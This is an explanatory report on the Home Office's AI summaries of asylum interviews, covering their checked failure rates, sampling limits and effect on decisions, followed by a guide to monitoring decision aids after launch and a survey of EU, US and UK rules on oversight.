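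By July 2026 specialists had checked 203 of the new summaries, and 45 (22%) had failed. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 139 passed, which leaves 19 unaccounted for. If the 203 were a random sample, the failure rate for all the new summaries was probably between 16% and 28%. If specialists concentrated on difficult cases, the overall rate could be lower.

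Summaries that failed or that a checker flagged went to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed. *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, an article by the legal information service EIN, reports that the campaigners therefore give a second failure rate of 15% (30 of 203). This is the better estimate if the second reviewers were correcting colleagues who had been too strict. But nobody rechecked the summaries that had passed without a flag, so neither rate includes faults that the first checkers missed in those summaries.

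Illingworth also quotes the rule for failing a summary, which the Home Office disclosed in September. A summary fails if the checker finds it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or gives it 2 or less for factual consistency. Relevance, one of the five criteria checkers score, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score cannot fail a summary on its own. A summary could therefore pass if it accurately described an applicant's family and journey but never mentioned that the police tortured the applicant, as long as the checker still found it useful for case orientation.

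The 22% and 15% figures may not measure the same thing as the pilot's 9%, though Open Rights Group describes both as significantly higher. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries for missing information. Under the new rule, missing information alone is not enough to fail a summary, which should reduce failures, but a summary can now fail for being unhelpful, which should increase them. The checkers and cases also differed, and the Home Office may have changed its instructions to the model. By the pilot's standard, the failure rate since the rollout could be higher or lower than 22%. The Home Office could find out by having the same specialists mark summaries from both periods under both rules.

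### How much checking is enough

Open Rights Group estimates that the 203 checks covered about 0.3% of the summaries written between April and July. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries were written. Illingworth explains that the estimate uses a total of about 70,000, based on an average of 17,515 cases a month over four months.

The tool probably produced fewer than 70,000 summaries. It had been in general use for only about three of those four months, and the whole queue had contained fewer than 70,000 cases the previous November. The monthly average may also include cases that had no interview to summarise. If the tool produced 20,000 summaries, specialists checked about 1% of them.

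A random sample of 203 summaries can estimate the overall failure rate to within about 6 points, whether it comes from 20,000 summaries or 70,000, so sampling a small percentage is not a problem. But the sample is too small for comparing groups of applicants. With 20 summaries from one nationality, the margin of error would be about 18 points.

Sampling on this scale also does little to protect individual applicants. If 15% of 20,000 summaries were faulty, caseworkers received about 3,000 faulty ones, and the second review found 30.

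The Home Office depends on caseworkers to notice the remaining faults in summaries. They can report problems by email, but sent only seven reports in four months. Perhaps they rarely spotted faults, or had no time to report them. In the pilot, checking was slower because summaries did not show where in the transcript each fact came from. The designers left this out to keep the tool simple. Applicants are most likely to notice an omission, but the Home Office does not tell them that it uses the tool, and they cannot see or correct the summary.

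There is even less evidence about the policy search tool. In April 2026 Norris told Parliament that specialists were still testing it, but by August a new minister, Anna Turley, had confirmed that testing had stopped. Open Rights Group found no quality checks on the text the tool generates. According to an earlier ministerial answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, the department logs every question staff ask the tool. If it also keeps the answers, specialists could still check a sample.

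Any error rate applies only to the model that produced the summaries. OpenAI told WIRED that it would retire GPT-4 in January 2027. WIRED says the tools use GPT-4, but Open Rights Group says they use the later GPT-4o, so the retirement may not affect them. If the Home Office does have to switch models, the 203 checks will be a poor guide to the new one's error rate.

### Fewer decisions and longer waits

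Open Rights Group also compared the promised time savings with official statistics. EIN reports that caseworkers made about 42% fewer initial decisions a month from April 2026 than in the same period of 2025. The average time between interview and decision grew by 29%. These figures conflict with the department's promise of faster decisions, but they do not show that the tools slowed caseworkers down.

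According to WIRED's reporting, which Bot Mutiny summarises, the number of people waiting for an initial asylum decision halved in the year to June 2026, so caseworkers had fewer cases to decide.

A shrinking queue can also lengthen the average wait. Suppose an office decides 100 cases a month, of which 83 are simple and take 30 days and 17 are complicated and take 150 days. The average wait is 50 days. A year later, the office has worked through most of the simple cases, so it decides 41 simple cases and 17 complicated ones a month. Monthly decisions have fallen by 42% and the average wait has risen by 29%, to 65 days, even though neither type of case takes longer than before.

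The Home Office launched the summarisation tool for all its asylum caseworkers at once, so there was no comparison group. A staggered rollout would have provided one. The 2025 figures also come mostly or entirely from before the policy search tool launched, and many of the caseworkers had probably left by 2026. The effect of the summaries can't be separated from the effects of these other changes.

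The tools can't have done much to shorten the queue either. The number of cases awaiting a decision fell by 36% between September 2024 and September 2025, but for most of that year, caseworkers outside the pilots had neither tool.

The sharp rise in appeals that WIRED reports is weak evidence of harm from the AI summaries, because new appeals had already grown from about 8,000 in 2022–23 to more than 29,000 in 2023–24, before the pilots began. Appeals also miss wrongful grants, since someone who wrongly receives asylum has no reason to appeal. After moving to a new case-management system, the Home Office could not tell its units how appeals against their decisions had turned out, though it expected to fix this by the end of 2025.

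### Reading everything in less time

The Home Office replies to its critics that trained caseworkers make every decision and that the tools only help them navigate the material. Norris told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that routine quality checks cover whether they considered every document submitted in support of it. Alsherif and Deen object that caseworkers do not have to check the AI's text against the original. Both statements can be true, because a caseworker can read a transcript without comparing it line by line with the summary.

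The duty to read everything is harder to reconcile with the 23 minutes saved, because the pilot measured that saving on reviewing transcripts. Open Rights Group's lawyers argue that it is difficult to see how caseworkers would save any time if they had to study the whole transcript to confirm the summary. They suspect that caseworkers rely on the summary for part of the work. For a 50-page transcript, the pilot's averages work out to 86 seconds a page without a summary and 59 seconds with one.

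An innocent explanation is that caseworkers often already know the case from interviewing the applicant. Most units follow an "interview-decide" model, in which the caseworker who interviews an applicant normally decides the claim too. In the inspectors' survey, 73% of caseworkers said they always or often worked this way. The Home Office designed the tool partly to help caseworkers refamiliarise themselves with a case. Someone who heard the applicant's account a few weeks earlier may need only a reminder to reread the transcript quickly without missing much.

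That explanation does not apply when the interviewer has moved on and a colleague takes over the case, which must happen fairly often in a service that loses 42% of its caseworkers a year. The colleague never heard the applicant and has only the transcript and the summary, so reading a third faster is more likely to mean skipping something.

The pilot recorded only how many minutes caseworkers spent, so its data can't distinguish quick readers from those who skipped pages. Reviewers could get better evidence from the decisions by listing the important facts that appear in a transcript but not in its summary, then checking how often caseworkers with and without the summary took those facts into account. If caseworkers with the summary overlooked them more often, some of the 23 minutes saved came from not reading the evidence properly. The Home Office has promised to publish new evaluations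 of the rollout, but it no longer has a group of caseworkers without the tool for comparison.

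## How to monitor a decision aid after it is introduced

The Home Office had no comparison group. An organisation can avoid this problem by planning its measurements before launch, while it still controls who gets the aid and when. Some measurements are made during the rollout, but others have to continue for as long as staff use the aid, because people change how they use it.

### A record of every decision

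At Georgia State University, software flagged students at risk of dropping out, and advisers decided how to help them. Schechtman and colleagues had unusually good records of the advisers' work, in which five advisers logged 5,269 meetings and picked their actions from a list of 20. The researchers estimate that about two in three actions plausibly drew on information the software could not have had. But they could not compare the advisers' choices with the predictions the advisers had been shown, because those predictions were unavailable.

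A log should record both the decision aid's contribution and the outcome. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* (Kirchhoff, Berns and colleagues, 2026) proposes a minimum set of records for hospitals, most of which would also suit a court or a hotline.

| What to record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Whether the case qualified for the aid and whether the aid was working | Counting the cases in which the aid could have mattered |
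| What appeared on the screen, when, and from which software version | Checking wrong scores and spotting a change of model |
| Whether the official opened it, and for how long | Telling use from availability |
| Time spent on the case and on the original documents | Seeing whether staff stop reading the file |
| The decision and any reason given | Override rates, overall and by type of case |
| Cases waiting and staff on duty at that moment | Reporting results by workload |

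The proposal is theoretical, and two of the researchers work for a company that develops diagnostic software. They accept that logs don't show what caused a decision.

Logging should begin in every unit a few months before the aid is introduced. This provides a baseline and means that staff with and without the aid are equally aware of being recorded.

### The official's own view

In a small random sample of cases, the software can prompt officials to enter a provisional decision before it displays the recommendation. This is the only part of the plan that shows deference case by case. If officials initially disagree with the aid in 200 of 1,000 sampled cases and then switch to its recommendation in 150 of those, their reliance level is 75%, with a margin of error of about 6 points. The 800 cases in which they already agreed don't contribute to that estimate, so the sample has to be larger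 than it first appears.

The office can check whether asking officials for their opinion before showing them the aid's advice made them more careful. Because the cases in which officials were asked first were chosen at random, the office can compare the final decisions in those cases with the final decisions in ordinary ones. If they differ, the measured level of reliance applies only to officials who have just been asked for their opinion.

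### Cases without the aid

Once every unit has the aid, the software should hide it from officials in a small random share of cases, such as 5%, while still calculating and storing the recommendation. The office can then compare how often decisions match the recommendation when officials see it and when they don't. The Dane County trial made the same comparison, with the aid hidden in about half of its cases.

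The same officials handle cases with and without the aid, on the same shifts and with the same queue, so differences between strict and lenient staff largely cancel out. The computer should choose which cases go without the aid, and the office should decide beforehand which emergencies always get it. A remaining weakness is that officials will notice when the aid is missing and may take extra care, which would make the aid look less useful than it is.

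### Reviewers who do not know what the aid recommended

Experienced staff should judge a random sample of decisions using the same documents the official had, with every trace of the aid removed. If the aid is an AI summary, they should read the full original. The sample should include cases where the official followed the aid, which most audits of drug alerts leave out.

Overrides are often rare, so a simple random sample contains few of them. If officials override 5% of recommendations, 600 randomly chosen cases include about 30 overrides. The office could instead review 300 overrides and 300 other decisions, then weight the results by how common each kind is. If 60% of the overrides and 55% of the other decisions are sound, the overall share of sound decisions is 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 55%, or about 55%.

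A second reviewer should review some of the cases again to check how consistent the judgements are. Physicians who rated the Kenyan clinics' notes often disagreed with each other, and such disagreement makes real changes harder to detect. If reviewers misjudge one decision in five at random, a true fall of 3 percentage points looks like a fall of 1.8, and the office needs nearly three times as many reviews to detect it.

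Combining these reviews with officials' first views directly measures automation bias, which is the share of cases in which the official's first view was sound but the official switched to a wrong recommendation.

### Outcomes and workload

Before launch, the office should choose which outcomes to measure and how long to follow them. It should prefer outcomes that are recorded whatever the official decides, such as hospital treatment for a child's injury. If an outcome can be observed only after some decisions, the office can still compare errors by using the cases where the aid was randomly withheld, as Ben-Michael and colleagues showed for bail decisions.

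The office should report every result separately for quiet, ordinary and busy periods, because an aid that helps in quiet periods and does harm in busy ones could appear to have no effect overall. It can define these periods in advance by the number of cases waiting per person on duty, and withhold the aid at the same rate in each.

To detect a difference in the aid's effect between busy and quiet periods, the office needs about four times as many cases as it would to detect an overall effect of the same size, assuming the two periods are equally common. Even with enough cases, isolating the effect of pressure would require chance staff shortages, such as those from sudden illness.

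### An example with 15 units

Suppose an organisation has 15 decision units and wants to introduce an aid over a year. It divides the year into six two-month periods. No unit has the aid in the first period, and three more units get it at the start of each later period. A computer chooses the order at random, preferably in public or in front of a witness, so that no manager can move a favoured unit forward.

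The basic model is the usual one for a stepped-wedge trial, with a fixed effect $\alpha_i$ for each unit:

$$Y_{ijl} = \alpha_i + \beta_j + \theta X_{ij} + e_{ijl}$$

Here $Y_{ijl}$ is 1 if decision $l$ in unit $i$ and period $j$ was sound and 0 if it was not. As before, $\beta_j$ is the calendar effect, $X_{ij}$ marks the units that have the aid, and $\theta$ is the aid's effect. With so few units, the standard formulas for statistical significance can mislead. It is safer to recalculate $\theta$ under thousands of other orders the lottery might have drawn and count how often the result is at least as large as the estimate from the actual order.

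In the last period every unit has the aid, so no unit is still waiting. That is when the random withholding should start.

### How many decisions reviewers must judge

Suppose 54% of decisions are sound without the aid, and the organisation wants to know if the aid lowers this to 51%. In a simple comparison of two groups, the number of reviewed decisions needed in each is

$$n = \frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times (0.2484+0.2499)}{0.03^2} \approx 4{,}350$$

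The 7.85 is the square of the 2.8 (before rounding) in the formula for the asylum pilots, so the chance of detection is again 80%. The two groups together need about 8,700 reviews.

That figure applies only if every decision is independent. For the 15-unit rollout, the analysis also has to estimate lasting differences between units and changes over time, which raises the total to about 28,000 reviews, or 310 per unit in each period. If the organisation decides 40,000 cases a year, reviewers would have to judge 70% of them. The total is higher still if results also vary from month to month separately in each unit.

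With a more realistic 2,000 blind reviews, the organisation could reliably detect only a change of about 11 points during the rollout, so these reviews are a check for large harm. To detect smaller effects, it has to use outcomes that it records automatically for every case, or wait for enough withheld cases to accumulate. If it withholds the aid in 5% of its 40,000 cases a year, it gets 2,000 withheld cases a year and needs a little over two years to collect 4,350 for review. If an automatically recorded outcome has similar percentages, about 2,280 withheld cases are enough, because the organisation can compare them with all the other cases, and collecting them takes about 14 months.

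### Why the effect drifts

Someone using an aid for the thousandth time may treat it differently from a newcomer. Only 51 of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed (19%) examined how the effect changed with repeated use or how much of it remained after the aid was removed.

In the simplest of their models, the chance that a person agrees with a recommendation they can see is

$$P(\text{agree}) = a + \beta_Z + \beta_S S$$

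Here $a$ is the chance that staff would have agreed with the recommendation without seeing it, and $\beta_Z$ is the change in that chance the first time they see one. $S$ rises from 0 for a newcomer towards 1 for someone who sees a recommendation in every case, and $\beta_S$ is how much that experience adds to the chance of agreeing. A positive $\beta_S$ represents growing automation bias. In a second model, each wrong recommendation makes staff less willing to agree next time, as in alert fatigue. In a third, staff gradually learn to agree more often when the aid is right and less often when it is wrong.

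Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that distinguish these changes. Suppose 54% of decisions are sound among officials who have never had the aid, 58% among those using it for the first time, 56% among those who have used it for a year, and 50% when experienced users lose it for a case.

| Effect | What it compares | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Long use and no use | 56 − 54 = +2 points |
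| Immediate | First use and no use | 58 − 54 = +4 |
| Habituation | Long use and first use | 56 − 58 = −2 |
| Skilling | Losing the aid after long use, and never having had it | 50 − 54 = −4 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate effect and habituation. Someone who measured only the 2-point global effect might conclude that the aid had always been slightly useful, and would miss that half of its initial benefit had gone. When the benefit fades, Wang and Baiocchi suggest further training, or offering the aid only where it is most likely to help. If the aid does harm at first and people then learn to use it well, they recommend practice on realistic cases before staff use it on real ones. Wang and Baiocchi also recommend interviews, because the numbers do not show whether officials have become too trusting or too dismissive.

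To track habituation in the 15 units, analysts can replace the single effect $\theta$ with a separate effect for each period since a unit began using the aid. This assumes that units starting in spring and units starting in autumn would respond to the aid in the same way. Otherwise, analysts could mistake a change in the cases or the staff for habituation.

Withholding the aid case by case is useful for a manager who wants to know what would happen if the aid disappeared tomorrow. In the example, it would compare 56% with 50% and find a benefit of 6 points. The office is only 2 points better off for having introduced the aid, because the other 4 points make up for skill that officials have lost.

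If nobody loses skill, withholding the aid rarely is better than withholding it half the time. In the model of growing automation bias, a long trial's estimate misses the global effect by

$$-(1-p)(2\mu-1)\beta_S$$

where $p$ is the share of cases with the aid and $\mu$ is the share of recommendations that are right. Suppose $\mu$ is 75% and long use raises agreement by 20 points. A trial that withholds the aid in half of the cases understates the benefit by 5 points, because its officials never become full-time users. One that withholds it in 5% of cases understates it by half a point.

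Measuring lost skill requires some people who never get the aid and others who stop using it after a period. Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge", which randomly assigns people to always have the aid, never have it, start using it at a set date or stop using it at a set date. Over six periods, that makes 12 patterns. Fifteen units would barely be enough to cover them, and many of the comparisons would depend on a single unit. Assigning individual officials to the patterns works better if colleagues don't influence each other much.

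The double wedge also needs many decision-makers. In simulations of growing automation bias, it estimated the global effect more accurately than randomising half of the cases only when there were more than about 175 decision-makers if past use had a strong influence, or about 3,700 if the influence was weak. A smaller organisation will probably do better with the simple rollout followed by occasional withholding. The theory also assumes that the aid does not change and recommends one option, which excludes most tools built on language models.

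### When to pause the aid

The organisation should decide which results will make it pause the aid before launch, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the aid as a success. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts at workshops run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described the lack of such thresholds as a gap in current practice.

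Some faults call for stopping the aid immediately. If a daily sample shows that it is reading earlier reports as zero, as happened in Allegheny County, there is no need to wait for evidence of harm. A death or serious injury after an official followed plainly wrong advice also calls for stopping the aid immediately, at least for that type of case.

An office needs a statistical rule to detect gradual harm, but frequent checks make false alarms likely. If it tests each month's new cases with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it has a 46% chance of pausing a harmless aid at least once in a year. Lowering the monthly risk to 0.4% reduces the yearly chance to about 5%, but the test then misses more real harm. One compromise is to investigate at the 5% threshold and pause the aid at the 0.4% threshold. An office could also pause on weaker evidence if the possible harm is severe and staff can manage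 without the aid.

A change in the override rate should lead to an investigation rather than a pause, since it may mean that the cases have changed or that staff have spotted a real fault. Kirchhoff and colleagues suggest breaking the rate down by role and seniority. If senior specialists override most alerts and junior staff accept most of them, either group may be making mistakes.

Pausing an aid can also do harm. Suppose 54% of decisions were sound before the aid, 51% are sound with it, and 48% are sound when experienced users lose it. The aid has made decisions worse, but switching it off would make them even worse until officials recover their skills. The office would see this in the cases where the aid is withheld, and could arrange retraining or extra staff before the pause. Kirchhoff and colleagues recommend deciding in advance who has the authority to suspend an aid and how staff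 will work without it.

### Objections

Monitoring on this scale takes a lot of staff time. If each review takes half an hour, 8,700 reviews take 4,350 hours, or nearly three people's work for a year. Participants in the NIST workshops also complained about paperwork, saying that organisations took months to approve even studies exempt from the usual ethics rules. Logging and withholding take little work once they are programmed, so a small office could do those alone and share the cost of reviewers with other offices that use the same aid.

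Relying entirely on a study from elsewhere is risky. Eleven American institutions tested the advising programme used at Georgia State, and only Georgia State found significant benefits.

The ethical objection is that withholding a useful aid harms people, but the amount of harm depends on the aid's effect, which is uncertain. Suppose 5% of people suffer some harm when officials decide alone. If the aid lowers this to 4%, withholding it from 2,000 people a year leads to about 20 extra cases of harm. If the aid raises it to 6%, an office that keeps using it without checking causes about 400 extra cases a year. The office could probably detect either effect after two years, and could then stop withholding the aid or stop using it.

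The argument for withholding a decision aid fails where the benefit is already clear, as with a warning that a patient has a life-threatening allergy to the drug just ordered. In such cases, the office can compare two versions of the warning. A staggered rollout is easier to defend than withholding, because few organisations can train everyone on the same day and a lottery is a fair way to decide who waits.

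Staff may feel watched, with some reason, because a record of how many seconds they spent on a file could easily be used in a disciplinary hearing. People who fear that may leave documents open without reading them. The evaluation needs patterns across many officials, so the analysts can work with coded identities that managers cannot look up. Someone may still need to trace who made a serious mistake, and staff should know the rules for that before logging starts.

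Setting targets for override rates can distort them. Rao and colleagues report that workshop participants raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being informative once people are under pressure to improve it. Officials can meet a target for a low override rate by following advice they doubt. If managers want a rate of at least 10% as proof that humans remain in charge, officials can override the aid in borderline cases where little depends on the decision. The office should not set individual targets for overrides. Blind reviews of randomly chosen cases are harder to manipulate, though officials may still learn to write for the reviewers.

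### What current rules require

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules. It treats many uses of AI in courts, policing and asylum as high-risk, along with AI in many medical devices. Suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", as quoted by activeMind.legal.

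According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation using the system must also monitor the system's operation, keep logs for at least six months, report risks and incidents, and inform the people subject to the decisions. But the Act ties this monitoring to the supplier's instructions for use (text published by INNOQ). If the instructions don't mention outcomes, Article 26 doesn't clearly require the organisation to measure them.

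Suppliers have a separate duty called post-market monitoring. Springlex's *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan* defines it as collecting and reviewing experience from use in order to find out whether the system needs correction. A supplier could meet that definition by collecting and reviewing accuracy figures and complaints, without knowing whether anyone made better decisions.

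These duties are not yet fully in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as those in courts and asylum, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Older systems are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The regulation also requires the Commission to publish guidance and a template for suppliers' monitoring plans by September 2, 2027, which would be an opportunity to ask for comparisons with and without the aid. It lets organisations that use high-risk systems process sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

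It is less clear what post-market monitoring suppliers must do before 2028. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists the requirement as applying to AI in certain regulated products since August 2, 2026, because it belongs to a part of the Act that was not postponed. But the rules that define those products as high-risk do not apply until 2028.

In the United States, the White House budget office's 2025 memorandum M-25-21 sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must assess the expected benefits and risks, train the staff involved, provide human oversight, and monitor performance and adverse effects, although they can waive these requirements in particular cases. The rules come closer to measuring outcomes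 than the European duties on users do, but they don't require a comparison group. They also don't apply to the county courts and child-protection agencies that use many of the best-studied American aids.

The US Food and Drug Administration requires manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that their medical devices may have caused. It can also order follow-up studies of some devices whose failure could do serious harm. A 2016 law exempts certain software aids from these rules if a doctor can independently review their reasoning.

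NIST's report sets no requirements. Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops and 87 papers, and found that monitoring lacks trusted standards and that there is too little research on how people and AI systems influence each other. The UK government's 2025 AI Playbook, which is guidance for public bodies rather than law, calls for meaningful human control and for monitoring throughout a tool's life.

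| | Human oversight | Monitoring | Outcomes with and without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, organisations using the aid | Required, by trained people with authority | Operation, incidents and six months of logs | Not required |
| EU AI Act, suppliers | Required in the design | Experience from use, under a written plan | Not required |
| US memorandum, federal agencies | Required | Performance and adverse effects | Not required |
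| US device regulator | Depends on the device | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | Only if it orders such a study |
| NIST report | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement |
| UK AI Playbook | Recommended | Recommended | Not required |

IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* calls for a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a defined trigger for stepping in, a route for raising problems, and a record of what happened, because an organisational chart is not evidence of oversight. An office that has set its thresholds for pausing the aid already has most of these.

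Incident reports have a more basic limit because they depend on someone noticing a particular harm and connecting it to the aid. If the share of sound decisions falls from 54% to 51%, 1,200 more people in 40,000 receive a poor decision, but each case could still look ordinary. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who ask how incident systems could ever record harm spread across thousands of people.

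The European minimum of six months for keeping logs is also too short for many outcomes. The Allegheny score, for example, predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years. An office that deleted its logs after six months would later learn whether the prediction was right but would have no record of what its staff had seen.
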